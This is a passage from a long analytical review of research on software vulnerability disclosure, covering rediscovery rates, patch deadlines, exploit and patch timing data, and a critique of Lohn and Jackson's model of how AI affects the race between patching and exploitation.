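Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, pointed out that the database often dated a flaw's discovery months late and left out many flaws altogether. It also had no measure of search effort, as Rescorla had acknowledged. If more people search each year, the number of finds can stay level while the stock of flaws shrinks, and in that case a flat curve would hide real depletion. Ozment also compared patch announcements with researchers' reports and found that several people had often discovered the same flaw in Microsoft products within a short time.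 He called this evidence rough, but it counts against a value of p_r near zero. The question stayed open for years. An abstract quoted by Schneier (2017), in *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery*, still described "little academic work on this issue". RAND researchers also attempted an estimate, and AI tools have since made rediscovery common.

### OpenBSD, milk or wine

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter repeated Rescorla's test with better records. They chose OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first and keep a public record of every code change. Starting from version 2.3, released in May 1998, they traced each flaw reported over the next 7.5 years to the version that introduced it. Of the 140 flaws, 87 were already in version 2.3. At least 61% of the lines in the last version they studied had not changed since version 2.3.

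They found strong statistical evidence that flaws in the old code were being found at a falling rate. Their counts show this decline and how much of it was offset by flaws in new code. Each row below covers five releases, or about two and a half years.

| OpenBSD versions | Flaws found from before the study | All flaws found |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 to 2.7 | 39 | 51 |
| 2.8 to 3.2 | 33 | 56 |
| 3.3 to 3.7 | 15 | 33 |

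The old flaws had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years after the study began. If their numbers decayed exponentially, the chance of someone finding a given old flaw within a year was at most 23%, almost exactly what Rescorla's pooled curve implies. The two studies therefore disagree less about how fast flaws are depleted than about whether there is evidence of depletion in the records at all. The 23% estimate covers discovery by anyone, so the chance that an attacker finds the flaw first must be lower.

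Like Rescorla, Ozment and Schechter could not measure the effort spent looking for flaws, so a loss of interest in old code would look the same as a shrinking supply of flaws. They reasoned that if even OpenBSD showed no improvement, less careful projects would not either. But OpenBSD did improve, and that does not show that Windows or Solaris did. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of the Firefox browser. They found that both became less vulnerable with age, but that newer developers did not necessarily write safer code.

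Rescorla's inequality also requires more than depletion. If the stock of flaws halves every few years, an attacker will probably find a given flaw eventually, but the benefit of fixing it arrives years later, while the attacks that follow the announcement arrive within weeks. The OpenBSD results rule out the simplest argument against disclosure, that p_r is zero, but the rest of the dispute depends on the costs of public and private exploitation.

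### Deadlines for makers

In Rescorla's model, a patch appears as soon as a defender reports a flaw. In practice, the software maker decides when to write it. Many researchers therefore set a deadline after which they would publish the flaw whether or not a patch existed. CERT/CC allowed 45 days, with extensions for difficult repairs.

Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and co-authors built an economic model of this practice, which Ozment summarises. In the model, a software maker prefers to develop a patch slowly because working faster costs more. The longer it takes, the more likely an attacker is to rediscover the flaw. Users bear most of the resulting losses, so the maker takes longer than would be best overall. A coordinator such as CERT/CC can correct this by threatening to publish earlier than the maker would like. Neither immediate publication nor permanent secrecy is best in the model, even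 if some users never install the patch.

A simplified calculation, with a formula of its own and not theirs, shows the mechanism. Suppose a patch on day T costs the maker K/T, so that doubling the time halves the cost. Attackers rediscover the flaw at a small daily rate r, after which users lose H a day until the patch comes out. The expected loss to users is then about r·H·T²/2. A maker that bears a share s of that loss will minimise

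K/T + s·r·H·T²/2

and release the patch on day T = (K/(s·r·H))^(1/3). The best day for makers and users together is the one with s = 1. A maker that bears an eighth of its users' losses takes twice as long as it should, for example 90 days instead of 45. The cube root also means that errors in r have a limited effect on the right deadline. If rediscovery is eight times less likely than the coordinator thinks, the best date for the patch is only twice as late. Uncertainty about rediscovery thus matters much less for choosing a deadline than for deciding whether to report a flaw at all.

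According to Ozment, Arora and his colleagues also found that immediate publication made makers issue patches sooner, and made them more likely to issue them at all, than when researchers held back. This supports what Weld Pond had claimed from experience in 2000. Immediate publication also increased the number of attacks, so users may still have been worse off. Ozment faults the deadline model for not weighing the harm from early publication against the risk of rediscovery, the central comparison in Rescorla's paper.

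In a game-theoretic model that Ozment also describes, Hasan Cavusoglu, Huseyin Cavusoglu and Srinivasan Raghunathan found that no single deadline suits every flaw. The coordinator should allow more or less time depending on how hard the patch is to write, how dangerous the flaw is and who uses the product. When a flaw affects several makers' products, no deadline can guarantee that all of them will release a patch.

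### Two decisions about speed

These studies split the problem of slow patching into two choices. The software maker decides how long users wait for a patch, and the machine's owner decides how long to wait before installing it. Each bears the expense of acting quickly, but some of the harm from delay falls on others.

The two choices also affect each other. A deadline that gives the maker less time can produce worse patches, and Beattie and his co-authors argue that owners who expect bad patches will sensibly wait longer to install them. The time saved before a patch is released can then be lost afterward. OpenSSL's developers had their first repair ready on the day of the announcement but had to correct it within days, and most owners who installed the first version never installed the correction.

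Owners who delay patching also put other people at risk. Slapper joined infected servers into a network that its operator could use to flood other sites with traffic, so an owner who expected a break-in to be easy to clean up was ignoring most of the damage. Rescorla mentions a proposal for the sites most likely to suffer such attacks to pay other owners to upgrade.

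## 2006–2020: measuring when exploits and patches arrive

Rescorla had to guess how long attackers keep a flaw to themselves, and Beattie and his co-authors could not estimate the chance of a break-in at all. From 2006 onwards, researchers used recorded dates instead of guesses, at first from public archives and later from security software on millions of ordinary computers. Each data set leaves out some kinds of flaw or attack, which affects the results.

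### Exploits and patches around the day of disclosure

Software makers and security firms describe flaws and their fixes in notices called security advisories. *Large-Scale Vulnerability Analysis* (Frei, May and colleagues, 2006) used more than 80,000 advisories to work out when each flaw was discovered and disclosed, and when an exploit and a patch appeared. *Modelling the Security Ecosystem* (Frei, Schatzmann and colleagues, 2009) used more than 200,000 bulletins to date the same events for about 27,000 flaws. It took exploit dates from four public archives of attack code, and patch dates from the bulletins of seven large software makers, including Microsoft, Apple and Oracle.

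They counted days from disclosure, which they defined strictly. An independent source had to describe the flaw free of charge and with a risk rating from experts, so a rumour on a mailing list did not count. These are their results for flaws disclosed between 2000 and 2007:

| | Before the day of disclosure | By the end of that day | Within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit available (9,243 flaws) | 15% | 78% | 94% |
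| Patch available (3,593 flaws) | 6% | 43% | 72% |

After 90 days, 13% of the flaws in the second row still had no patch. Frei and colleagues concluded that exploits had become available faster than patches every year since 2000.

The two rows cover different sets of flaws, however. The first includes only flaws with a published exploit, and the second only flaws that one of the seven makers eventually patched. Flaws that were never patched are missing from both the 72% and the remaining 28%, so the patch figures are too favourable. Exploits were also ahead of patches among flaws with both an exploit date and a patch date, but only 743 of the 27,000 flaws had both.

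The jump from 15% to 78% on the day of disclosure is also hard to interpret. Some of those exploits probably existed earlier, and their owners published them once the vulnerability was public. People may have written others that day after reading the announcement or studying the patch. The first group would be zero-days and the second n-days, but records that give only the calendar day cannot separate them. Criminals also have no reason to post their tools in a public archive, so exploits may have existed earlier than the archive shows.

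Frei also fitted a formula to the exploit dates in his doctoral thesis. Abraham and Nair (2015), in *A Predictive Framework for Cyber Security Analytics Using Attack Graphs*, reused it to predict how the risk to a small company network changes as its flaws age:

F(t) = 1 − (k/t)^a, with a = 0.26 and k = 0.00161

Here t is the number of days since disclosure and F(t) is the share of exploits that have appeared by then. The formula gives 81% after one day, 92% after 30 days and 96% after a year, close to the archive figures. But Abraham and Nair treat F(t) as the probability that an exploit exists for any flaw. The archives contained exploits for a little over a third of the flaws, so the chance that a randomly chosen flaw had a public exploit after one day was closer to 30% than to 81%.

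### Why the average misleads

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy report that Householder and co-authors studied a larger set of 75,807 catalogued flaws in 2020 and found public exploit code for 3,164 of them, about 4%. The median time until someone published the code was 2 days, but the mean was 91 days.

Both numbers can be right. Suppose 100 flaws have public exploits, 90 of which appear on day 2 and 10 on day 892. The median is 2 days and the mean is 91, yet no exploit appears anywhere near day 91. An owner who relied on the mean and waited two months to patch would be too late for 90 of the 100 flaws.

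The mean also gives the wrong answer in the system-days formula. Take 1,000 systems, an average patching delay of 144 days, and a patch released on the day of disclosure:

| Value used for L, the days until exploitation | Exposure per flaw, in system-days |
|---|---|
| The median, 2 days | 142,000 |
| The mean, 91 days | 76,600 |
| Each flaw's own date, then averaged | 127,800 |

A calculation based on the mean misses two fifths of the exposure. By day 892 only two of the 1,000 systems are still unpatched, and by day 2,000 practically none are. If the ten late exploits had appeared on day 2,000, the mean would have risen to 202 days, but the exposure would hardly have changed. A few very late exploits can therefore make the typical window look much safer than it is. The median gives a closer estimate here only because most of the exploits were early, and it does not cover the 96% of flaws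 for which the study found no public exploit.

Medians also depend heavily on which flaws a study includes. In their own data from 2026, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found a median of 610 days between disclosure and the first public exploit, but neither this figure nor the 2-day one is a general speed of exploitation. Their sample consisted of 1,337 flaws that attackers are known to have used, and it left out any flaw whose exploit could not be shown to come after disclosure. The middle half of the intervals ran from 75 to 1,593 days.

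Times to exploit can also cancel out in an average, because zero-days count as negative. If attackers use one flaw 60 days before its patch and another 60 days after, the mean is zero, which describes neither flaw. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy therefore report positive and negative intervals separately.

### Attacks that began before disclosure

Public archives show when someone posted an exploit, but not when someone first used it. Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, looked for the first use in records from 11 million computers running products from the antivirus company Symantec. Since February 2008, the company had logged the programs that consenting customers downloaded, including malware that nobody had yet identified.

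They began with a list of known flaws and the malware that exploits each one. From Symantec's antivirus records, they got the fingerprints of the malware's files, which are short codes computed from each file's contents. They then searched the download log for the earliest appearance of each fingerprint. They counted a flaw as a zero-day if one of these files was on someone's computer before the flaw became public, regardless of when it was patched.

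The search found 18 zero-days, including 11 that nobody had previously identified as zero-days. The attacks lasted between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure. Bilge and Dumitras give an average of 312 days, although the dates they list for the 18 flaws average about 360. For 14 of the 18 flaws, the files reached 32 computers or fewer out of 11 million.

After disclosure, the number of attacks rose 2 to 100,000 times, and the number of different malicious files rose 183 to 85,000 times. The study concludes that criminals watch announcements closely and quickly reuse exploits that have already worked. The size of the increase is uncertain because attacks were counted as downloads before disclosure and as antivirus detections after it. The earlier counts also include only files that Symantec later recognised, so they may miss some early activity.

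The 312-day figure could be too low or too high. Two of the 18 attacks appear in the month the download log begins, so they may have started earlier, and Bilge and Dumitras treat the durations of those two as lower bounds. But the method can also date an attack too early, because it links a flaw to a family of malware and then counts every file in that family. If a worm had been spreading for months before its developers added the new exploit, its older files would count as zero-day attacks. This matters most for the two largest cases, with 450,000 and 1.5 million computers, which are the only ones linked to several malware families.

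The method also missed 24 zero-days that Symantec's own analysts had reported, mostly because the malware changed its file with each copy or because attackers hid the exploit in a document. Attacks that nobody ever discovered could not appear in the sample, and the most careful attackers are the most likely to go undiscovered.

These results affect Rescorla's argument against reporting flaws, which assumed about a month of private use. If private use lasts 312 days and patching takes 144 days on average, private use adds 217% to the system-days of exposure. Disclosure then helps when the chance of rediscovery exceeds 32%, compared with 83% under the one-month assumption.

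The result also depends on attack volume. If each unpatched machine faces m times as many attacks per day after disclosure as before, private use adds 217%/m to the harm, or about 2% if m is 100. In Rescorla's version with slow depletion and a 3% discount rate, private use had to add more than 12% for disclosure to be worthwhile, so m would have to be below 18. Bilge and Dumitras measured increases both above and below 18. So although Rescorla's guess about duration was far too low, his conclusion may still hold for flaws that a few attackers use on a few victims, unless those victims matter much more than the rest.

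### Private stocks of exploits

People who find flaws can also sell them or keep them for later. According to Frei and colleagues, two companies that openly bought flaws to protect their customers and inform the makers published 793 of them between March 2003 and December 2007, about a tenth of all flaws published for the affected makers. For some flaws in the study, the companies' records also show when a buyer or maker first knew of them. By 2007, insiders had known about 80% of these flaws for more than 30 days before the public did. That share is not typical of all flaws, since the dates come largely from companies that handled flaws in confidence.

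The market also provides indirect evidence of rediscovery. A flaw loses nearly all its value once it becomes widely known, and Frei and colleagues note that sellers therefore tend to choose the quickest buyer over the highest bidder. Sellers would have little reason to hurry if rediscovery were as rare as Rescorla's estimates suggested. Their haste shows that they fear losing their secret, but it does not measure how often they lose it.

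In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation published a study of exploits that private developers had kept to themselves. Lohn and Jackson later compared the development times of 160 of these exploits with the dates in a public exploit archive. The two curves were close, which suggests that private professionals work at a similar pace to people who publish their exploits. The comparison is weakened because Lohn and Jackson did not know how many flaws the developers had left unexploited. They chose the number that made the curves fit best, about 80, so the match is evidence only about the shape of the curves, not about the share of flaws that ever get an exploit.

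### Exploits made from patches

In 2008 Brumley and co-authors showed that a computer can generate exploits from patches. Some flaws let a program accept input that it should refuse. The patch for such a flaw adds a check, which anyone can find by comparing the old program with the new one. An input that the new version rejects and the old version accepts is a good candidate for an attack on any machine still running the old version.

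Automatic exploit generation makes Rescorla's idea of silent repairs much less promising, because an attacker can work from the unpatched and patched versions without an announcement. It also limits L, the days of grace after a patch, to the time attackers need to derive an exploit. Frei and colleagues list this kind of reverse engineering as one possible reason exploits appeared so soon after disclosure. People had long compared versions by hand, and language models can now do much of this work.

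A patch can also expose products other than the one it repairs. *The Attack of the Clones* (Nappa, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) identified 80 flaws in code that two applications shared, such as components common to the Firefox browser and the Thunderbird email program. The two patches for each flaw came out a median of 11 days apart, and in one case 118 days apart. During that gap, attackers can learn from the first patch how to break into the other application, whose users have nothing to install. In the exposure formula, the flaw is an n-day in the patched application and a zero-day in the other.

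### Patching on 8.4 million computers

Earlier studies of patching had mostly scanned servers from outside, as Rescorla did, which cannot detect a document reader or media player on somebody's laptop. Nappa and colleagues used Symantec's records, covering five years and 8.4 million computers, to follow 1,593 flaws in ten Windows applications, including four browsers, Adobe Reader, Flash Player and Word. They worked out which versions each computer had installed from the files on it. They then estimated how long computers stayed vulnerable using survival analysis, a statistical method for studying how long members of a group remain in some state.

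For the median flaw, half the vulnerable computers were patched within 45 days. Software developers' computers took 24 days, and even security analysts' took 18. Software makers were usually prompt, as patching began within a week before or after disclosure for 77% of the flaws.

For the median flaw with a known exploit, at most 14% of the vulnerable computers had the fix when the exploit came out. In the system-days formula, this head start removes at most 14% of the exposure that an exploit on patch day would have caused. If half the computers patch within 45 days, reaching 14% takes about 10 days. All but one of the exploits that Symantec detected in real attacks appeared while more than half of the computers were still vulnerable.

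Google's Chrome browser, which updated itself automatically, was the only one of the ten applications whose fixes reached 90% of vulnerable computers for more than 90% of the groups of flaws studied. This supports Ranum's belief that programs should install their own fixes, although Chrome's users may also differ from those of the other applications.

A computer could also become vulnerable again. Printer software, for example, sometimes installed an old version of Adobe Reader for viewing the manual. Another computer might have the latest Flash plug-in in its browser but a forgotten copy of Flash inside an old Adobe Reader. An attacker could reach the old copy by sending a PDF file, while the owner reasonably believed the machine was safe. Nappa and colleagues demonstrated two attacks on forgotten versions. The system-days formula doesn't account for computers becoming vulnerable again because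 it assumes that the number of unpatched systems can only fall.

Like the study of zero-days, this one covers only people who ran Symantec software and agreed to share data, and they may be more careful than average. It includes no servers or industrial machines. The exploit dates come from a public archive and Symantec's records. An exploit that attackers kept hidden would be dated too late or not at all, so the 14% is a maximum.

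### Which half-life to use

Lohn and Jackson cite this study for their half-life of 100 days, though the median Nappa and colleagues give is 45 days. Lohn and Jackson say their figure may be too slow because it includes some of the time software makers spent developing patches, and that they cared more about how the quantities relate than about exact values. But the result depends heavily on the half-life. *Monthly Patch Release Schedules* cites older data, published by the researcher Eschelbeck in 2004, in which half of the vulnerable machines on the internet had the patch after 21 days and half of the internal company systems had it after 62 days.

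The table converts each half-life into exposure for 1,000 systems, assuming that patching follows an exponential curve.

| Half the systems patched after | Average delay (1/β) | Exposure if exploitation starts on patch day | Exposure if it starts 55 days later | Share removed by the head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days (internet-facing machines, 2004) | 30 days | 30,300 | 4,900 | 84% |
| 45 days (Nappa and colleagues) | 65 days | 64,900 | 27,800 | 57% |
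| 62 days (internal machines, 2004) | 89 days | 89,400 | 48,400 | 46% |
| 100 days (Lohn and Jackson) | 144 days | 144,000 | 98,500 | 32% |

The 100-day figure is therefore best treated as a cautious assumption about slow patching. It is higher than all three other estimates, and it fits organisations that test patches before installing them better than it fits home users with automatic updates. With a half-life of 45 days, 55 days of warning would remove more than half of the exposure.

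All four half-lives describe the slowest owners poorly. On an exponential curve with a half-life of 45 days, 90% of computers would have the fix after 150 days. In Nappa's study, only Chrome reliably reached 90%. For flaws that attackers keep using for years, exposure depends more on these slow owners than on how quickly the first half of owners patch.

### Writing a patch and installing it

In 2017, Frank Li and Vern Paxson measured how long software makers take to write security patches, and Lohn and Jackson later fitted a curve to their data. For 78% of the flaws, the patch existed before disclosure. For the other 22%, the fitted curve implies that half of the patches came within about 10 days of disclosure, while the average was 29 days, again because a small number of patches came very late.

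The curve is a Weibull distribution, which can describe waiting times in which the chance of an event changes over time. Here the chance falls, so a flaw that has gone unpatched for months is less likely to get a patch tomorrow than one disclosed last week, presumably because the maker has moved on to other work. Lidestri and Rowe, in *Quantifying the Milestones of Cyber Vulnerabilities*, also found that Weibull curves fit the times between the main events in a flaw's life, and that patching slows markedly five years after release.

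Frei's older figures are less favourable to makers, with only 43% of patches out by the day of disclosure. Makers may have become faster, or the difference may come from which products were studied and what counted as a patch. Frei and colleagues found that makers had patched 77% of high-risk flaws within 30 days of disclosure but only 56% of low-risk ones. They doubted that low-risk flaws are harder to repair, and concluded that a maker's priorities matter at least as much as the technical work.

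The delay in writing patches looks short partly because these measurements start at disclosure. A maker may have worked on a patch in private for months before that, and if an attacker already knows of the flaw, each of those days adds to the harm. The zero-day attacks that Bilge and Dumitras found lasted an average of 312 days before disclosure, longer than any average installation delay in the table. Those victims needed someone to notice the attack, because faster installation could not have helped them, and neither could faster patch writing if the maker had not yet learned of the flaw.

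Once a flaw was public, installing the patch took far longer than writing it. If makers had a patch ready for 78% of flaws and took 29 days on average for the rest, the average wait for a patch was about six and a half days across all flaws. The average wait for installation was 65 days when calculated from Nappa's half-life and 144 days from Lohn and Jackson's. Writing every patch instantly would have shortened the combined wait by only 4% to 9%, while installing patches twice as fast would have shortened it by almost half.

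## 2022: the race between patch and exploit as one calculation

By 2022, researchers had separately measured how long software makers take to write patches, how long system owners take to install them, and how long exploits take to appear. Lohn and Jackson combined the three in one model to ask where advances in AI would help defenders most. They published the mathematics in July 2022 and a policy report in August.

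The model starts on the day of disclosure and covers only flaws that have no patch on that day, about 22% of the total. For each later day, it gives the share of systems that attackers could break into because an exploit exists and the owner has not installed a patch.

### The three curves

For patch writing, Lohn and Jackson use a Weibull curve. The share of flaws with a patch after t days is

1 − e^(−(t/18.2)^0.57)

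The scale, 18.2 days, is the time by which 63% of the patches exist. The shape, 0.57, sets how fast the daily chance of a patch falls over time; with a shape of 1, it would stay constant. For a flaw that still has no patch, the daily chance is about 11% just after disclosure, 4% on day 10 and 1.5% on day 100.

The data for this curve come from Li and Paxson's *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (2017), which covers fixes for more than 3,000 flaws in 682 open-source projects, so the curve may not describe commercial makers such as Microsoft. According to a shorter version that USENIX published under the same title (2018), Li and Paxson estimated disclosure dates from the publication dates of web pages about each flaw. If they missed the earliest page, they dated the disclosure too late, and a patch written after the real disclosure could seem to come before it. The true share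 of flaws without a patch at disclosure may therefore be higher than 22%.

Patch deployment follows the exponential curve from the system-days formula, with an average delay of 144 days. The share of systems that have installed a patch t days after its release is

1 − e^(−t/144)

For exploits, the share of flaws that have one after t days is

0.135 · t^0.349 · e^(−0.00079t)

The power of t rises steeply and then flattens, because a tenfold increase in days multiplies it by only 2.2. The exponential shrinks slowly and keeps the result below 100%. The formula gives 13% on day 1, 30% on day 10 and 62% on day 100.

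### Working out day 55

Owners can install a patch only after the maker has written it, so the model has to add the two delays. Suppose a patch comes out on day 20. By day 55 owners have had 35 days to install it, and 1 − e^(−35/144), or 22%, have done so. Repeating this for every possible release date, and weighting each date by its probability, gives the share of systems with the patch on day t:

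patched(t) = ∫₀ᵗ w(τ) · (1 − e^(−(t−τ)/144)) dτ

Here w(τ) is the probability per day that the patch comes out on day τ. The formula gives about 22% of systems patched by day 55, which leaves 78% unpatched. If every patch had been ready at disclosure, 68% would still be unpatched, so the time spent writing patches accounts for about ten percentage points.

By day 55, 52% of flaws have an exploit, so the exploitable share is 0.78 × 0.52, or 41%. The next table gives the same calculation for other days.

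| Days since disclosure | Flaws with a patch | Systems still unpatched | Flaws with an exploit | Exploitable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | 98% | 30% | 29% |
| 30 | 74% | 90% | 43% | 39% |
| 55 | 85% | 78% | 52% | 41% |
| 100 | 93% | 60% | 62% | 37% |
| 365 | over 99% | 11% | 79% | 8.5% |

The exploitable share peaks on day 55, when installation starts removing exposure faster than new exploits add it.

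The 41% is an average over all flaws. On day 55, about half of the flaws leave 78% of their systems open to attack, and the other half leave none open because they have no exploit. An owner concerned with one particular flaw would learn more from finding out whether an exploit exists than from the average.

### Which improvement helps most

Lohn and Jackson then changed one delay at a time. The table below shows their scenarios, recalculated from the published parameters. The last column, which they do not report, is the area under the curve, which is the number of days an average system is open to an existing exploit. Multiplying it by the number of systems gives exposure in system-days.

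| Scenario | Highest exploitable share | Share on day 100 | Exploitable days per system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delays as measured | 41% | 37% | 105 |
| Makers write patches instantly | 36% | 31% | 85 |
| Owners install patches five times faster | 28% | 10% | 27 |
| Attackers write exploits instantly | 100% | 60% | 173 |
| Exploits and patches are both instant | 100% | 50% | 144 |
| Exploits are instant, installation is five times faster | 100% | 15% | 58 |

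Faster installation reduces exposure by far the most. Installing patches five times as fast removes about three quarters of the exposure, while eliminating the delay in patch writing removes less than a fifth. The table covers only flaws without a patch at disclosure, so instant patch writing would help less across all flaws. If the other 78% follow the same exploit and installation curves, it would reduce total exposure by about 5%.

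Instant exploits raise the exploitable share on day 100 by about 60%. If makers could also write patches instantly, the share would still be about a third higher than with the measured delays, since owners would install the patches as slowly as before. Lohn and Jackson conclude that an AI system equally good at writing patches and exploits would favour attackers. Attackers can use an exploit without the owner's approval, but a patch helps only after the owner decides to trust it.

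These results match the published ones, with two exceptions. The policy report states that installing patches five times faster would lower the peak by about 25%, but the printed parameters give about 31%. It also states that this would cut the number of exposed computers on day 100 "by 400 percent", which is impossible because a count cannot fall by more than 100%. The calculation gives a fall of about 75%.

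### A misprint and a curve that falls

The technical paper misprints equation 11, the formula for combining the two patching delays. The equation multiplies the share of patches written so far by the share of systems patched so far and adds up the products over all days. Both shares are running totals, so the sum counts the same patches again on each later day. By day 55 it reaches about 5, but a probability cannot exceed 1. One of the two totals must be a probability per day instead, as in the formula for patched(t) above. With that change, the calculation reproduces the published 41% on day 55 and 8.5% after a year, so the error seems to be in the printed equation and not in the computation behind the results.

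The exploit curve peaks at about 80% near day 442 and then wrongly declines, to 68% on day 1,000 and 44% after five years. The share of flaws for which someone has written an exploit can't fall, because exploits don't disappear. This error has little effect on the results, because only about 6% of systems are still unpatched when the decline starts. Holding the curve at its peak would add less than a day to the 105 exploitable days.

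The fault probably comes from how Lohn and Jackson adapted their source. In *The Effect of Common Vulnerability Scoring System Metrics on Vulnerability Exploit Delay* (2018), Feutrill, Ranathunga and colleagues fitted a power law with an exponential cutoff to the time between disclosure and the first public exploit. They used it for the probability that an exploit appears on a given day, which can fall over time. Lohn and Jackson used the same type of curve for the running total.

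### What the exploit curve measures

The 80% peak is a more serious problem. Lohn and Jackson attribute it to flaws that never get an exploit, but Feutrill and colleagues had already excluded those flaws. They started with the 22,048 flaws, out of 106,764 in the official catalogue, that had a public exploit. They then dropped the 80.4% of exploits published on or before the day of disclosure. For the rest, the fitted median was 47 days, and 80% of the exploits had appeared by day 431.

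Lohn and Jackson's curve passes through those two points. Its 80% is therefore the share of late exploits that had appeared by then. The 41% exploitable share on day 55 applies only to flaws that had neither a patch nor a public exploit at disclosure.

To correct for this, suppose that the exploits Feutrill and colleagues dropped were available from the day of disclosure. About 91% of flaws with a public exploit would then have one by day 55, and 71% would be exploitable that day. The exploitable share would peak at about 84% in the first week or so, instead of on day 55. But only about a fifth of all flaws had a public exploit, so a randomly chosen flaw would have about a 15% chance of being exploitable on day 55. The published 41% is therefore too low for flaws with a public exploit and too high for the rest.

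These corrected figures are rough, because the dropped exploits are not all zero-days. Feutrill and colleagues note that an exploit released on the day of disclosure usually comes from a researcher who worked with the maker, so a patch probably exists too. Catalogue entries created late also distort the dates. According to *Generating Informative CVE Description From ExploitDB Posts by Extractive Summarization* (2021), 73.5% of the exploits in a large public archive that could be matched to a catalogue entry were older than the entry. For exploits published in 2019, the share was only 13%. In one extreme case, the entry was created ten years after the exploit.

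The curve may also be out of date. For flaws disclosed since 2017, Feutrill and colleagues found a median of 8 days to exploit, and 80% of exploits had appeared by day 48. With those numbers, the exploitable share on day 48 would be about 65%, compared with 41% in the model. However, part of this acceleration appears only because their records end in July 2018. That is too early to include any exploit for these flaws that took two years to write, so the recent median will eventually be longer.

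The comparison with private developers does not establish how quickly exploits are developed either. Lohn and Jackson added about 80 unexploited flaws to the RAND data to make it match the public curve, which makes professional developers look slower than they were. Half of the flaws in their curve take longer than 47 days to exploit, whereas *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on how AI affects organisations with weak defences, cites the same RAND study for an average of about three weeks from flaw to exploit.

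### When one delay affects another

Multiplying the unpatched share by the share of flaws with an exploit is valid only if the two shares are unrelated. Lohn and Jackson acknowledge that they may be related, suggesting that flaws that are quick to exploit may also be quick to patch.

If so, the model overstates the danger. Suppose that on day 55 owners have left 60% of systems unpatched for the flaws with an exploit and 98% for the others. The average is still 78%, but the exploitable share is 31% (0.52 × 0.60) instead of 41%. This would happen if owners waited for news of an exploit before patching, as many did during the Slapper outbreak.

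Patches can also lead to exploits, because attackers can use a patch to work out the flaw it fixes. The policy report mentions such exploits, but the model leaves them out. According to *CyberBinGym* (2026), working out a flaw from its patch has usually taken skilled people days or weeks. The paper introduces a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can do it from compiled programs alone. If an agent could produce an exploit as soon as the patch came out, and nobody had one before, each system would be exploitable for an average of 144 days. Writing the patch faster would make that period start sooner but would not shorten it.

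The model leaves out zero-days because its exploit curve starts at zero on the day of disclosure. We can include them by taking the row for instant exploits and adding the days of exploitation before disclosure. A zero-day that attackers use for a week before disclosure leaves each system exploitable for 180 days on average, and installing patches five times faster would cut that by 64%. Bilge and Dumitras found that zero-day attacks last 312 days on average before disclosure. For an attack of that length, the total is 485 days, and the same speedup cuts it by only 24%.

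### Whether installation still comes first

For flaws that become exploitable around or after disclosure, faster installation reduces exposure more than faster patch writing under all of these corrections. With the published exploit curve, instant patch writing removes 19% of the exposure and fivefold faster installation removes 74%. With instant exploits, they remove 17% and 66%. Any realistic exploit curve for these flaws lies between the two, so errors in the curve cannot reverse the order. Replacing the 100-day half-life with the 45 days measured on home and office computers narrows the gap, but even with instant exploits, instant patch writing removes 31% and faster installation 55%.

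The ranking depends on how slow installation is now. If owners already installed patches five times faster, writing and installing a patch would each take about 29 days on average, and speeding up either would be equally useful.

Lohn and Jackson's prediction that instant exploits would raise exposure by 60% is less reliable. They assume a baseline in which exploits usually take weeks to appear, but most of the public exploits in their source already existed on the day of disclosure. For flaws with public exploits, much of the predicted increase had therefore already happened by 2018.

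The model also assumes that patches arrive and spread at the same speed however many other flaws are waiting. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption and has flaws join a queue, which defenders work through one at a time. If defenders can fix μ flaws a week and γ new ones arrive, the average time from joining the queue to being fixed is 1/(μ − γ) weeks. For a team that can fix ten flaws a week and receives eight, that average is half a week. If the team receives 9.5, the average is two weeks, so a rise of less than a fifth in the number of new flaws makes the delay four times longer.

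Cosandal and colleagues also count attackers, which makes their measure closer to Schneier's curve of danger than a simple share of exploitable systems would be. Each attacker draws in others at a rate λ and leaves at a rate θ, so the group grows at the rate λ − θ. If it grows faster than defenders can discover flaws or clear the queue, the expected number of exploits per flaw is infinite. For example, the chance that a flaw is still waiting might shrink by 8% a day while the number of attackers grows by 10% a day. The few flaws that wait very long would then attract enough attackers to dominate the average. No real flaw attracts infinitely many attackers, and in a second version of the model, interest in a flaw fades with time. In one of their examples, AI speeds up attackers and defenders by the same factor, and the number of attackers still comes to grow faster than defenders can discover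 flaws.

A backlog of reported flaws can also make patch writing the main constraint, contrary to Lohn and Jackson's conclusion. According to Aspen Digital, the AI developer Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to their maintainers. Only 75 had been patched by May 22, 2026. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they could not design fixes fast enough. Anthropic reported these flaws privately, so the delay in patching them comes before public disclosure, a period that Lohn and Jackson's model does not cover. The delay adds to exposure only if attackers find the same flaws before they are patched, and attackers can also use AI to search the public code.

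## 2023–2026: exploits that arrive before the patch

Lohn and Jackson assumed that attackers usually need weeks after disclosure to produce an exploit. Google now estimates that, for flaws attackers are known to have used, exploitation begins a week before the patch on average. How well this often-quoted estimate supports the claim that defenders can't patch fast enough depends on which flaws the average includes and how analysts date the attacks.

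### From 63 days to minus seven

The figures come from Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that investigates break-ins and counts time to exploit from the patch. Duo's *Attackers are getting faster at exploiting flaws* gives Mandiant's averages up to 2022, and Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite the 2023 average. The two most recent averages are in Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, an account of Mandiant's latest annual report.

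| Period | Average time to exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 63 days |
| 2020–early 2021 | 44 days |
| 2021–2022 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 (estimate) | −7 days |

*M-Trends 2026*, Google's own announcement of the report (Kutscher, 2026), also gives the −7 figure as an estimate. Kutscher takes it to mean that attackers now routinely exploit flaws before a patch exists.

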